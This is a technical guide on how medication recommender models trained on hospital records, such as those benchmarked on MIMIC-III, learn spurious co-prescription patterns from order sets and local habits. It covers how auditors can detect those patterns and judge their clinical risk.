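# Spurious co-prescription patterns in medication recommenders: how to detect them and judge the clinical risk

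## What medication recommenders do and what can go wrong

A medication recommender is a model that takes a patient's record and proposes a set of drugs. It is intended for clinicians who have to choose many drugs at once for a patient with several diseases. Researchers train these models on electronic health records (EHRs), which are hospitals' digital records of diagnoses, procedures, test results, notes and drug orders. Training adjusts the model until its proposals resemble what clinicians prescribed to past patients.

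Clinicians order some drugs together because one makes the other necessary. They order others together out of departmental habit or because the drugs share an order set, a hospital's preassembled list of orders that a clinician can place all at once. A model that learns only to reproduce prescriptions can pick up both kinds of pattern. If it relies on habits and order sets, it may recommend drugs that a patient does not need and perform worse in hospitals where these differ.

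### From a patient's record to a set of drugs

*SafeDrug* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual formal statement of the task. A patient's history is a sequence of visits, each with three lists: diagnosis codes, procedure codes and drugs. Each list is encoded as a row of zeros and ones, with one place for every code in the vocabulary. For a given visit, the model takes as input the diagnoses and procedures from that visit and all earlier ones. It gives every drug a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above a threshold (0.5 in SafeDrug).

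Many models also use the drugs prescribed at earlier visits as input. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Generation Net for Medication Recommendation*, found that in most visits a large share of the drugs had already appeared in the patient's history. Their model, COGNet, therefore either copies each drug from an earlier prescription or proposes a new one. Saxena and Shibata (2026), in *GraphDiffMed*, tried adding age, sex and laboratory results. *Fine-grained List-wise Alignment for Generative Medication Recommendation* (2025) adds text from clinical notes, including allergies and the drugs a patient was taking on admission.

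Whatever the inputs, the training target is the prescription on record. Write *m* = 1 if clinicians prescribed a drug at that visit and *m* = 0 if they did not, and write *o* for the model's score. The main training loss in SafeDrug adds up, over all drugs,

−[ *m* log *o* + (1 − *m*) log(1 − *o*) ].

For a drug on the record, raising the score from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts this term from 0.69 to 0.11. The formula doesn't include the reason for the order or what happened to the patient afterwards, so the reduction is the same whether the drug treated a disease or was ordered as part of a form.

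Some models use co-prescription (two or more drugs recorded for the same patient in the same visit) more directly. COGNet has a graph that links any two drugs ever recorded in the same visit. Wu and colleagues justify this by noting that some drugs work better together, such as ranitidine and sucralfate for acute gastritis. But a single shared visit is enough to create a link, so the graph doesn't distinguish drugs that were prescribed together for a reason from those that coincided by chance. COGNet also recommends drugs one at a time, so the drugs already chosen can influence the next. *DNMDR* (2025) also builds a drug co-occurrence matrix from hospital records.

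### The MIMIC-III benchmark

Most of this research uses MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It covers 46,520 patients and 58,976 admissions between 2001 and 2012, mostly involving intensive care. Researchers filter the data before training. Yang and colleagues, for example, drop patients with only one visit because their model uses earlier visits as input. They then convert the drug codes to the third level of ATC, an international drug classification. At that level, different drugs in the same class share a code.

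Saxena and Shibata's version of the benchmark keeps 6,350 patients and 15,032 visits, with 1,958 diagnosis codes, 1,426 procedure codes and 145 drug classes. These patients are about one in seven of the original group, and all of them were admitted more than once. The benchmark varies between papers. *HADRec* (2026) has the same number of patients but a smaller drug vocabulary, while *MiranDa* (2024) has a much larger cohort because it also keeps patients with a single admission.

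| Version of MIMIC-III | Patients | Visits | Drug classes | Average drugs per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 6,350 | 14,995 | 131 | 11.44 |
| Saxena and Shibata | 6,350 | 15,032 | 145 | not given |
| *HADRec* | 6,350 | 2.37 per patient | 110 | 19.57 |
| *Fine-grained List-wise Alignment for Generative Medication Recommendation* | 6,226 | 14,207 | 151 | 23.36 |
| *MiranDa* | 28,345 | 35,926 | 197 | 28.97 |

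Before comparing two published scores, a buyer should check that they come from the same row of such a table. For the usual cohort of about 6,350 patients, about 20 drug classes per visit is a reasonable working figure.

*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also describes how the benchmark simplifies prescribing. The benchmark merges every drug from an entire admission into one set, although clinicians revise their orders as the patient changes. In MIMIC-IV, the larger successor collection from the same hospital, the sets of drugs ordered at different moments of one admission have an average overlap of only 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. So two drugs that count as co-prescribed may have been ordered days apart for unrelated reasons. The benchmark also leaves out dose and route, and its drug classes are coarse. For example, heparin and enoxaparin, two drugs against blood clots, share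 a code, yet Chen and colleagues note that only heparin is safe in severe kidney impairment.

### The Jaccard and F1 scores

Two scores dominate the literature, and both compare the recommended set with the recorded one. The Jaccard score is the number of drugs that appear in both sets, divided by the number that appear in at least one. The F1 score combines precision (the share of recommended drugs that are on the record) with recall (the share of recorded drugs that the model recommended). It is their harmonic mean:

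F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Li, Pan and Qi (2026) follow one intensive-care patient through two stages of their medication recommender, EviDrug, in *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization*. The patient's record held six drug classes. The first stage recommended nine, of which four were on the record, so precision was 4/9, recall 4/6 and F1 0.533. The recommended and recorded sets together covered eleven classes, so the Jaccard score was 4/11, or 0.364. The second stage removed two of the five extra classes, an anti-infective and an analgesic, which raised precision to 4/7, F1 to 0.615 and Jaccard to 4/9, or 0.444.

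The scores improved because those two classes were missing from the record. The calculation did not include whether the patient was in pain or had an infection.

The same arithmetic helps in checking published figures. Wu and colleagues repeat the average of 11.44 recorded drugs per visit, but COGNet recommends 28.09 on average and reaches an F1 of 0.687. At those averages, even a model that found every recorded drug would score only about 0.58. This comparison is approximate because the number of drugs varies between visits, but the gap between 0.58 and 0.687 is wide enough to make the 11.44 figure doubtful.

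EviDrug reached a Jaccard score of 0.499 and an F1 of 0.645 on MIMIC-IV in November 2026, ahead of the twelve published methods that Li and colleagues compared it with. The Jaccard score means that about half of all the drugs either recommended or prescribed were in both sets.

### Matching past prescriptions and prescribing well

Suppose the patient above had a seventh class on the record only because an admission form has it ticked by default. A model that leaves the drug out scores 4 matches from 7 recommended and 7 recorded, an F1 of 0.571. A model that has learned the form's default adds the drug and scores 0.667. The gain would be the same if the drug were a treatment the patient badly needed. The central problem with the benchmark is that both training and the final score reward a model as much for learning a local habit as for learning a clinical reason.

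Testing on held-out patients does not protect against spurious patterns. Yang and colleagues follow common practice and split MIMIC-III at random into training, validation and test sets, so all three sets come from the same wards with the same forms. If relying on a local habit improves predictions on the training set, it also improves them on the other two.

Some agreement with recorded prescriptions is also very easy to achieve. In the MiranDa version of MIMIC-III, the class for additives to intravenous fluids appears 33,501 times in 35,926 hospitalisations, and a class of common painkillers appears 32,359 times. If each class is counted at most once per admission, a model could recommend both to every patient and be right about nine times in ten for each. Repeat prescriptions also raise the score. On MIMIC-IV, EviDrug has an F1 of 0.743 for drug classes that the patient had received in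 an earlier recorded visit and 0.463 for classes new to that patient's record. Clinicians are more likely to want advice about new drugs, and the overall average hides how much weaker the model is on them.

The record is an imperfect standard in other ways. Several drugs may be acceptable where the clinician recorded only one. Chen and colleagues give the example of metoprolol and carvedilol for heart failure, where a model that proposes the unrecorded drug is penalized for a sound choice. Recorded prescriptions also contain mistakes, and Yang and colleagues note that doctors may prescribe interacting drugs in error. Chen and colleagues address the problem of alternatives by using multiple-choice questions in which something in the patient's record rules out each wrong option, but the correct answers are still the orders that clinicians placed.

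Wu and colleagues count COGNet's ability to mimic physicians' prescribing as a strength. Saxena and Shibata, however, list as one limitation that agreement scores are a proxy for clinicians' behaviour and do not measure whether a treatment was the best one. The second view is the right one for anyone who has to approve a system, because a high Jaccard score is good evidence that a model predicts what the hospital would have ordered but weak evidence that the order was right.

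### When a co-prescription correlation is spurious

Some of the drug pairs that a recommender learns have a sound clinical reason. Furosemide, a diuretic, makes the kidneys excrete potassium, so clinicians often give potassium alongside it. A model that scores potassium higher for patients on furosemide has learned a pattern that reflects this pharmacology. *Drug Recommendation toward Safe Polypharmacy* (2018) lists similar pairs among the strongest that its model learned, including lopinavir with ritonavir, an HIV combination in which ritonavir slows the breakdown of lopinavir, and salmeterol with fluticasone, two inhaled drugs for asthma. The model also gave a large weight to phenylephrine, commonly used as a decongestant, with hydrochlorothiazide, commonly used for blood pressure. The reason for that pairing is much harder to see.

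A spurious co-prescription correlation is a statistical link between drugs that does not reflect a clinical reason to give one because of the other, so it may fail in another setting. A useful check is to imagine the same patient without the first drug and ask whether the reason for the second would change. Without furosemide, for example, a patient usually has much less reason to take extra potassium. Two drugs that merely share an order set may fail this check, but some such pairs pass it. An order set for surgical patients can sensibly pair an opioid with a laxative, because opioids cause constipation. Finding a pair on an order set is therefore only a reason to suspect that the link is spurious, and someone with clinical knowledge has to decide whether it is.

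Harder cases arise when both drugs are justified but neither is a reason to prescribe the other. Heart failure, for example, can call for both furosemide, a diuretic, and a beta blocker such as carvedilol. The disease is then a confounder, a common cause of two prescriptions that do not cause each other. A model that infers the beta blocker from the diuretic gives a defensible answer as long as the patient has heart failure. But patients with kidney or liver disease also receive furosemide, and for them the same inference may add a beta blocker without an indication, a condition that justifies prescribing it.

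Whether a link is spurious also depends on the claim drawn from it. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu, 2025) describes how a proton pump inhibitor, which reduces stomach acid, might appear to improve cardiovascular outcomes simply because patients take it with aspirin. There is a good reason to prescribe the two together, since aspirin can damage the stomach lining, but the apparent benefit to the heart is spurious.

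A correlation can be spurious in this sense even if it is strong, stable over years and present in every test set drawn from the same hospital.

### What the literature asserts and what it has tested

Papers on medication recommendation now commonly raise this worry. *CIDGMed* (2024) adjusts a model's drug probabilities with estimates of how strongly a diagnosis or procedure causes a prescription, to correct bias. *CafeMed* (2025) describes confounding and spurious correlations as basic problems of observational data. Mesinovic and colleagues warn that a model that encodes "statistical artefacts of prescribing behaviour" may recommend ineffective or harmful treatments once it is used elsewhere.

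Saxena and Shibata make the most specific claims. They write that standard attention mechanisms, which weigh different parts of a patient's history, often overfit "institution-specific co-prescription artifacts", and that a newer variant can still learn unsafe correlations in rare drug combinations. Both claims are plausible, but they test neither. They train and score their model only on MIMIC-III, which comes from a single hospital, so they cannot tell which prescribing patterns are peculiar to that hospital. They also do not report separate results for rare combinations.

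Li and colleagues come closer to the distinction that matters by separating co-prescription records, which describe what occurs together, from diagnosis–drug associations, which describe support for a drug under a given code. But those associations are still counts of what the same clinicians did, so they include any prescribing habit tied to a diagnosis. EviDrug has results from three collections of hospital records, but Li and colleagues train a new model on each, so the results don't show how a model from one hospital would perform at another.

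A better-established example comes from outside drug recommendation. Mesinovic and colleagues describe a study of pneumonia risk in which models learned to classify patients with asthma as lower risk. The training hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, and the models learned the effect of that care as if it were a property of the disease. Models can therefore learn patterns that reflect local practice rather than medicine. How often this happens with pairs of drugs in medication recommenders needs to be measured.

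### The order of an audit

An auditor first searches the records for drugs that occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Order sets, departmental routines and shared indications will explain many of these pairs, and clinicians can mark the ones that lack a reason. For each marked pair, the auditor can then change one drug in a patient's record and measure how much the model's score for the other changes. Rarely prescribed drugs and combinations need a separate check because common classes dominate the averages and hide them.

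The auditor then tests the model on data from other hospitals and later years. A score can fall in a new setting for many reasons, and an auditor who already knows which drug pairs the model relies on can check whether they explain the fall. The next step is to judge the clinical risk, because relying on a pair matters less when it adds an unnecessary vitamin than when it adds an unnecessary anticoagulant. It is worth choosing a correction only after this step. The auditor then has to repeat the earlier tests on the corrected model before a hospital decides whether to use it, for which patients, and who will monitor it.

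## Tracing where co-prescription patterns come from

Two drugs can appear on the same record because of clinical need, illnesses that occur together, treatment protocols, order sets, prescribers' habits or the hospital's choice of which drugs to stock. Data processing can also create pairs that no clinician ordered. A count of shared admissions doesn't show which of these causes produced a pair, so an auditor has to look at how the records were created.

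### Measuring how often drugs occur together

*HI-DR* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) measures co-prescription in two ways. One divides the number of visits with both drugs by the number of all visits. The other divides it by the number of visits with one of the two drugs, so each pair has two values, depending on which drug is used. In MIMIC-III, these two values were often quite different. For example, nearly every patient on a rare drug may also receive a common painkiller, while few patients on the painkiller receive the rare drug.

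Common drugs pair with almost everything, so the auditor also has to correct for frequency. Lift does this by comparing the share of admissions with both drugs to the share that chance alone would produce:

lift = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)].

P(A) is the share of admissions with drug A. Two unrelated drugs have a lift of about 1, and a lift of 2 means they occur together twice as often as they would by chance. Lift is erratic when counts are small, but for common drugs, auditors can use it to rank pairs to investigate.

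### Pairs that data processing creates

Processing errors are worth ruling out first because they are easy to find and distort the rest of the analysis. Backenroth, Chase and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring prescribing patterns using regression and electronic health records*, used software to extract drugs and diseases from clinic notes in New York. The software mapped the phrase "influenza vaccine" to two codes, which therefore always occurred together. A similar error can arise with ATC codes. Aspirin has one code as a painkiller and another as a drug against blood clots, so a conversion that keeps both records one tablet as two drug classes. The auditor can catch such errors by tracing a sample of high-lift pairs back to the original records and checking that each pair came from two separate orders.

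Merging all the drugs of an admission into one label creates many more doubtful pairs. *ARMED* (2026) still uses such labels for 462,084 MIMIC-IV admissions, which average 12.4 drug classes each. An admission with 12 classes contributes 66 pairs, however far apart the drugs were ordered.

Chen and colleagues found a mean Jaccard score of 0.054 between orders within one admission, which is about the score for two sets of ten drugs that share one drug (1/19, or 0.053). The score compares orders, not the doses that patients received. An infusion ordered on Monday may still be running on Wednesday without a new order. "Co-prescribed" drugs may therefore have overlapped in the patient's body or may never have been given together. Telling which requires start and stop times or the nurses' record of doses.

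Merging can also pair a drug with a treatment that reverses its effect. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2013), in *A Quantitative Method for Assessment of Prescribing Patterns Using Electronic Health Records*, examined orders at a South Korean hospital before and after blood tests that showed high potassium. Orders for potassium chloride fell by more than a third, while orders for sodium polystyrene sulfonate, a resin that removes potassium, rose 4.75-fold. If a patient received potassium before the test and the resin after it, a merged label shows the two as a co-prescription. The same happens when one antibiotic replaces another. After a positive test for *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection, orders for metronidazole rose 2.66-fold while clinicians cut back on the antibiotics that might have caused the infection.

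Patients who stay in hospital longer also receive more drugs of every kind, which can push the lift of unrelated drugs above 1. An auditor can reduce this effect by counting drugs together only if a patient received them within the same 24 hours, or by comparing admissions of similar length.

### Using timing to look for a clinical reason

Order times can also provide evidence that a pair has a pharmacological basis. Yoon and colleagues' prescription change index divides the number of orders for a drug on the day of a clinical event and the day after by the number on two earlier days, skipping the day immediately before the event. In their example, 34 orders before and 12 after give an index of 12/34, or 0.35. They treat an index above 1.5 as a sign that clinicians are using the drug to treat the event, and an index of 0.667 or lower as a sign that clinicians are stopping it.

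The test of the index covered ten drugs and 3,868 observations of high potassium in 1,698 patients. Seven drugs behaved as standard medical knowledge predicts. One of them was amlodipine, a blood pressure drug that has little effect on potassium, and its orders barely changed (an index of 0.93). Clinicians should have stopped the other three drugs, but orders for them fell too little or not at all. One of these was losartan, which can raise potassium and had an index of 1.04.

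For a pair such as furosemide and potassium, the auditor could use a low potassium result after the start of furosemide as the event. A jump in potassium orders after that result would support a clinical reason for the pair. A flat index is weaker evidence against one because, as the losartan result shows, clinicians don't always act on a real connection. The method also helps little when clinicians anticipate a problem and order both drugs at once, as they may with an opioid and a laxative, because orders placed in the same minute could also come from an order set.

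### Order sets and protocols

Good evidence indicates that the design of an ordering screen changes what clinicians order. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, describes a hospital that made a platelet count the default after blood transfusions. Orders rose from 7% to 59.4% of patients, then fell to 7.5% when the hospital reversed the change. That fall makes it hard to attribute the rise to a general trend. However, this example involves a laboratory test, not a drug.

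Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues (2013), in *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool*, report a similar effect for a treatment. They removed starch, a fluid given by infusion, from a prescribing template but left it available elsewhere in the system. Average use fell from 480 ml per patient to 21 ml. Clinicians had already intended to use less starch, so the template change may not have caused the whole fall.

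Protocols can create drug pairs directly. *The Impact of Care Bundles on Ventilator-Associated Pneumonia (VAP) Prevention* describes the four-element ventilator bundle that the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US non-profit organisation, introduced in 2004. One element is preventing stomach ulcers, usually with an acid suppressant, and another is preventing clots in the deep veins, often with heparin. The systematic review *What are effective strategies for the implementation of care bundles on ICUs* reports each of these two elements in 21 of 27 ventilator bundles. A clinician who follows a bundle with both elements will often prescribe both drugs, though neither drug is the reason for the other.

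A hospital can have an order set that many of its clinicians don't use. In *Effectiveness of a standardized electronic admission order set for acute exacerbation*, only 47% of admitting physicians used the order set for chronic lung disease. Use can also change quickly. In *Outcomes of an Advanced Epic Personalization Course on Clinician Efficiency*, the share of orders that clinicians placed through order sets rose from 16.2% to 40% after software training. An auditor therefore needs a log of which orders came from which set, and when. If there is no log, looking for groups of drugs that many patients start in the same minute is a reasonable substitute.

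### An invented example: heparin and an acid suppressant

In a hypothetical hospital, clinicians use an order set containing heparin and an acid suppressant in 1,000 of 2,000 admissions.

| Hospital A (invented) | Admissions | Heparin | Acid suppressant | Both | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the order set | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 810 | 1 |
| Without the order set | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
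| All admissions | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 820 | 1.64 |

Across the hospital, half of patients receive heparin and half receive the suppressant, so 25% would receive both by chance. The actual share is 41%, a lift of 1.64 (0.41/0.25). But among patients whose clinicians used the order set, 90% receive each drug, so 81% would receive both by chance, and 81% do. Among the other patients, the share expected by chance is 1%, which also matches the actual share. Within each group, patients who receive heparin are therefore no more or less likely to receive the suppressant than patients who don't.

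The overall link arises because both drugs are common in one group and rare in the other. If two drugs are unrelated within every group, then

lift = 1 + Cov(*p*, *q*) / (*p̄* × *q̄*),

where *p* and *q* are the shares of patients in a group who receive each drug, *p̄* and *q̄* are their averages over all admissions, and Cov(*p*, *q*) is their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. In the example both shares are 0.4 above average in one group and 0.4 below it in the other. The covariance is therefore 0.16, and 0.16/0.25 accounts for the extra 0.64. Length of stay inflates lift through the same arithmetic.

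A causal diagram of the example has an arrow from the order set to heparin and another from the order set to the acid suppressant. A patient's risk of clots has its own arrow to heparin, and the risk of stomach bleeding has one to the suppressant. There is no arrow between the two drugs. The order set is a confounder: seeing heparin on a record makes it more likely that the clinician used the order set, which in turn makes the suppressant more likely. Cancelling the heparin would not change the patient's need for the suppressant. (In real patients heparin can itself cause bleeding, which would add an arrow that the example leaves out.)

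Suppose 300 of every 1,000 heparin patients need the suppressant, and a model recommends it to all 1,000. At Hospital A, 820 of them have it on their record, so the model's precision is 82%. At a second hospital, where clinicians give the drug only to the 300 who need it, precision is 30%. The model makes 700 unneeded recommendations at each hospital. At Hospital A, at least 520 of these count as correct on the benchmark, because no more than 300 of the 820 recorded prescriptions can have been necessary.

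Unnecessary acid suppression on this scale is realistic. *Assessment of the appropriateness of stress ulcer prophylaxis practice among hospitalized patients* (2026) found that 90.8% of 552 patients in ten Lebanese hospitals did not meet the 2024 criteria for prophylaxis. *Appropriateness and inappropriate medication predictors of stress ulcer prophylaxis* estimated that 60.31% of intensive-care patients at one hospital may not have needed their acid suppressant.

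Real data will be less tidy than the example. Some clinicians accept every item in an order set and others untick most of them, which leaves a link between the drugs even among records where the set was used. An order set for ventilated patients may also identify people who need both drugs. Splitting the records by order-set use would then also remove the link, but that wouldn't show that either drug was unnecessary.

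### Stock lists, prescribers and differences between hospitals

Even without an order set, a hospital's list of available or preferred drugs limits the pairs that a model can learn. *Effect of Lemborexant‐Based Sleep Medication Formulary on Benzodiazepine Reduction and Clinical Outcomes* (Aoki, Takada and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese hospital that made lemborexant its first-choice sleeping drug in April 2024 and switched all 104 care pathways and prescription sets that contained a sleeping drug to lemborexant. Over the next year, the average monthly volume of lemborexant rose from 2,320 to 3,019, while that of the most common strength of etizolam, an older sedative, fell from 2,541 to 484. The hospital also trained its staff, so the figures don't separate the effects of the list, the prescription sets and the training.

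After such a change, any drug that patients often take with a sleeping drug starts to appear alongside a new one. The usual benchmark would not show part of this shift because zolpidem, another of the older drugs, has the same third-level ATC code as lemborexant. An auditor should therefore look for effects of the stock list in individual drug names and compare them with the dates the list changed.

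Individual prescribers also differ. *Derivation of a risk-adjusted model to predict antibiotic prescribing among hospitalists* compares the amount of antibiotics that doctors at four US hospitals prescribed with the amount predicted from their patients' characteristics. A quarter of the ratios of actual to predicted prescribing were above about 1.25, and the highest exceeded 3.30. But a doctor's ratio varied substantially between periods, so an auditor needs data from several periods before attributing a pattern to that doctor's habits.

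Studies compare hospitals on single drugs more often than on drug pairs. One study that covers a pair, *Trends and hospital practice variation for analgesia for children* (Eltorki, Hall and colleagues, 2024), examined 86,111 emergency visits for sickle-cell pain at 34 US children's hospitals. Among patients who received an opioid, the share who also received an anti-inflammatory painkiller ranged from 14.7% at one hospital to 93.5% at another, with the middle half of hospitals between 77.8% and 89.2%. The data didn't include pain severity, so some of the range may reflect differences between patients.

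US guidelines recommend this combination, although on low-certainty evidence. A model trained at the hospital with 14.7% would learn to leave out a recommended drug. Auditors who search only for pairs with a high lift would miss this omission, so they should also check whether pairs that guidelines recommend are unusually rare.

The share of variation in prescribing that institutions explain depends on the drug. In *Institutional and Regional Variation in Opioid Prescribing for Hospitalized Infants*, differences between hospitals explained about 16% of the variation in whether infants received opioids, and 20% of the variation for methadone. In *Patient Characteristics and Practice Variation Associated With New Community Prescription*, differences between general practices explained only 2.6% of the variation in new sleeping-drug prescriptions after critical illness in the UK, with adjustment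 for patients' characteristics.

Hospitals treat different mixes of patients, so an auditor has to compare patients with the same conditions before attributing a drug pair to local habit. Across 117 hospitals for US veterans, the share of admissions for heart and circulatory disease ranged from 5.5% to 38.2%, according to *Developing a template matching algorithm for benchmarking hospital performance*. Hospitals at the upper end of that range will prescribe heart drugs together more often, even if every hospital follows the same prescribing rules.

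### The missing link between drugs and diagnoses

Such a comparison would be easier if each order named its indication. Records usually list a patient's diagnoses and drugs separately, with no link between them. *Comparison of a Prototype for Indications-Based Prescribing With 2 Commercial Prescribing Systems* lists clinicians' lack of time and poor software design among the reasons. Adding an indication field helps only if clinicians fill it in correctly. In one study covered by *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems*, the odds of an accurate entry were about a quarter as high when prescribers chose from a list as when they typed the reason themselves.

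Without reliable indications, the auditor has to infer them. Backenroth and colleagues tested two ways to find the drugs that clinicians used for high blood pressure. They compared 46,722 patients with the condition to 76,391 without it, using one random visit per patient. The simpler method counted how often each drug appeared in the two groups. The other used regression to estimate each drug's association with high blood pressure, adjusting for the patient's other recorded conditions and drugs. The researchers then checked the 30 strongest associations from each method against a reference list of drugs and their indications.

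Regression found 23 drugs that the reference list gives for high blood pressure, while simple counting found 13. Counting ranked metformin, glipizide and insulin near the top because many people with high blood pressure also have diabetes, but none of the three was in the regression's top 30. The adjustment was incomplete, because warfarin, a drug against blood clots, stayed on the list even though its odds ratio fell from 4.25 to 1.83. Backenroth and colleagues conclude that clinicians were prescribing it for other conditions that are more common in people with high blood pressure. They also found that their regression identified too many drugs as significant, so an auditor should treat its results as leads for clinicians to review.

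An auditor can test a drug pair the same way, by predicting the second drug from the first, then adding the patient's conditions, the ward and the use of order sets to see how much of the association remains. In the invented example, patients on heparin have about 21 times the odds of receiving an acid suppressant, but the odds ratio falls to 1 once the auditor adds order-set use to the regression. If an association disappears only after the auditor adds a diagnosis, a shared condition is the more likely source. An association that remains after every adjustment may have a pharmacological reason, or the records may lack the variable that explains it.

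### Diagnosis codes assigned after discharge

Any adjustment for diagnoses is limited by the accuracy of the diagnosis codes, which hospitals often write for billing. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025) warns that coders may omit conditions, exaggerate them or record diagnoses that doctors were still considering. Coders typically assign the codes after discharge, and the codes don't show when a diagnosis was made. In MIMIC-IV, trained staff assign them after reading the signed notes. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the database keeps no log of changes.

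Ramadan and colleagues trained models to predict death in hospital from an admission's diagnosis codes alone, to show how much the codes reflect hindsight. The best model scored 0.976, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its most informative codes included cardiac arrest and brain death. The researchers also reviewed 92 published studies that used MIMIC data to predict events within an admission, and found that 37 used codes from the same admission as inputs.

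These results concern mortality, so the size of the effect on drug recommendation is unknown. But recommenders such as SafeDrug also use the current visit's codes, and some codes describe the consequences of treatment. Heparin, for instance, can cause a dangerous fall in platelets, and this reaction has its own diagnosis code. A model that receives the code as input can recommend heparin because the drug has already harmed the patient. MIMIC doesn't flag which diagnoses were present on admission (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *LeakBench*), so an auditor can't simply filter out the later ones. Procedure codes pose the same problem.

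Diagnosis codes that result from treatment can also bias the auditor's own regression. Suppose either of two drugs can cause a low platelet count. Among patients with that diagnosis, those who did not take the first drug are more likely to have taken the second. The two drugs then appear negatively associated, even if clinicians prescribe them independently.

As a safeguard, the auditor can repeat the analysis using only diagnoses from earlier visits. Ramadan and colleagues consider it safe to assume that clinicians already know about chronic conditions such as diabetes. However, earlier diagnoses leave out the acute illness that brought the patient to hospital, which explains much of what clinicians prescribe there. To account for that illness, the auditor needs the admission note or a dated problem list. It is worth having a clinician read these records for the pairs with the highest lift.

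## Finding out whether a model relies on companion drugs

A doubtful drug pair in a hospital's records is a problem only if the model uses it. A model may recommend an acid suppressant because the patient has a bleeding ulcer, or because the patient is on heparin and the training hospital orders the two drugs on one form. In the second case heparin is a companion drug, a drug whose presence in the record raises the model's score for another drug. Either reason can lead to the same recommendation, so the auditor has to edit the record and measure how the score changes.

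The edit has to affect the part of the model that contains the co-prescription pattern. Some models take the patient's drugs as input, but others get co-prescription information only from a table that researchers compute before training, and deleting heparin from the patient's record does not change that table.

### Where co-prescription enters each design

GAMENet (2019) is an early example of a design that many later recommenders share. It combines a graph of drugs that clinicians ordered in the same visit with a memory of the patient's earlier visits. Kim and colleagues describe how such models usually work. The model condenses the patient's diagnoses and procedures into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the patient's health. It computes another vector for each drug from the graph. It then gives more weight to drugs from earlier visits when the patient's health was similar, and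 combines all of this into a score for each drug.

The model uses the graph to replace each drug's vector with a weighted sum of that vector and those of its neighbours. In COGNet, which has a similar graph, a link between drugs *i* and *j* has the weight 1/√(*dᵢdⱼ*), where *dᵢ* is the number of links that drug *i* has. The weight doesn't depend on how many visits the two drugs shared. After two rounds of averaging, neighbouring drugs tend to have similar vectors, so a patient who matches one tends to match the other. Kim and colleagues report that even drugs that clinicians rarely order together get similar vectors, and that this leads models to recommend unnecessary drugs.

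Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Context-Aware Safe Medication Recommendations with Molecular Graph and DDI Graph Embedding*, take frequency into account in their model, Carmen. They had a good reason to look at prescribing context. Testosterone and estradiol have very similar molecular structures, so a model that uses only structure can confuse them, although clinicians use them for different purposes and alongside different drugs. Carmen computes a context for every drug as

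*C* = *D* + tanh(*DW*) ⊙ (*AD*).

Each row of *D* summarises the diagnoses and procedures that occur with one drug. *A* is the co-prescription table, in which each drug's row adds up to 1. *W* is a set of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry. Suppose an acid suppressant shares 60 visits with heparin, 30 with furosemide and 10 with levothyroxine. Its row in *A* is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so heparin's diagnoses and procedures have a weight of 60% in the acid suppressant's row of *AD*. The tanh term, which lies between −1 and 1, controls how much of *AD* enters the final context.

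This route can raise the acid suppressant's score for a patient with a blood clot, even though the clot is a reason to give heparin but not the acid suppressant. Carmen's patient input contains only diagnoses and procedures, so the auditor has no heparin entry to delete and has to change the table instead.

HI-DR's graph links each pair of drugs in both directions, using the two values that Kim and colleagues calculated for the pair as weights. Removing the whole graph barely changed the Jaccard score on MIMIC-III, from 0.6281 to 0.6312. The DDI rate, the share of recommended drug pairs that appear on a list of known interactions, rose from 0.0802 to 0.0845. So a co-prescription graph in a model's design is weak evidence that the model's accuracy depends on the graph. But HI-DR could still learn drug pairs without the graph, because it chooses drugs one at a time and takes its earlier choices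 into account.

COGNet, which also chooses drugs one at a time, computes at each step

P(next drug) = softmax(*hW* + *b*).

The vector *h* combines the patient's current diagnoses and procedures with the drugs already on the list. *W* and *b* are learned, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. If the model has already chosen heparin, heparin is part of *h* and can raise the probability of an acid suppressant.

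Wu and colleagues designed COGNet's copying step to work at two levels: the model gives more weight to earlier visits with similar diagnoses and procedures, and then weights the individual drugs prescribed at those visits. HI-DR has a similar copying step, and combines it with the prediction of new drugs as follows:

score = λ × P(new) + (1 − λ) × P(copied).

The model learns λ during training. If λ = 0.6 and an acid suppressant has a probability of 0.10 as a new drug and 0.50 as a copied one, its score is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.26. More than three-quarters of that score comes from copying.

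HI-DR copies from the three most similar visits, including visits by other patients. For about 93% of patients, none of the three was their own, so the model can copy a companion drug the patient has never taken. When Kim and colleagues restricted copying to the patient's own earlier visits, the Jaccard score fell to 0.5298. A version that used both other patients' similar visits and the patient's full history reached only 0.5368, so having other patients' prescriptions to copy can't by itself explain the gain.

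Retrieval systems look up other patients' prescriptions when they make a recommendation. *PACE-RAG* (Huh, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system built around a large language model, which is trained on text and can read clinical notes and write a drug list. The system picks out phrases from the current note, such as a symptom, and finds earlier patients with similar phrases. It then lists the drugs that doctors used for that symptom and checks a draft prescription against the list. It keeps the patient's current drugs unless the patient's record documents a reason to remove one, such as an adverse effect, and it adds a drug only if the retrieved cases support it.

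Huh and colleagues warn that retrieving similar patients can cause "majority bias", in which a model repeats the most frequent prescriptions. They instruct PACE-RAG to leave out routine drugs and to return nothing if the retrieved cases don't link a drug to the symptom. This safeguard is sensible, but a local prescribing habit could still pass if doctors at the hospital usually write down a plausible reason for it.

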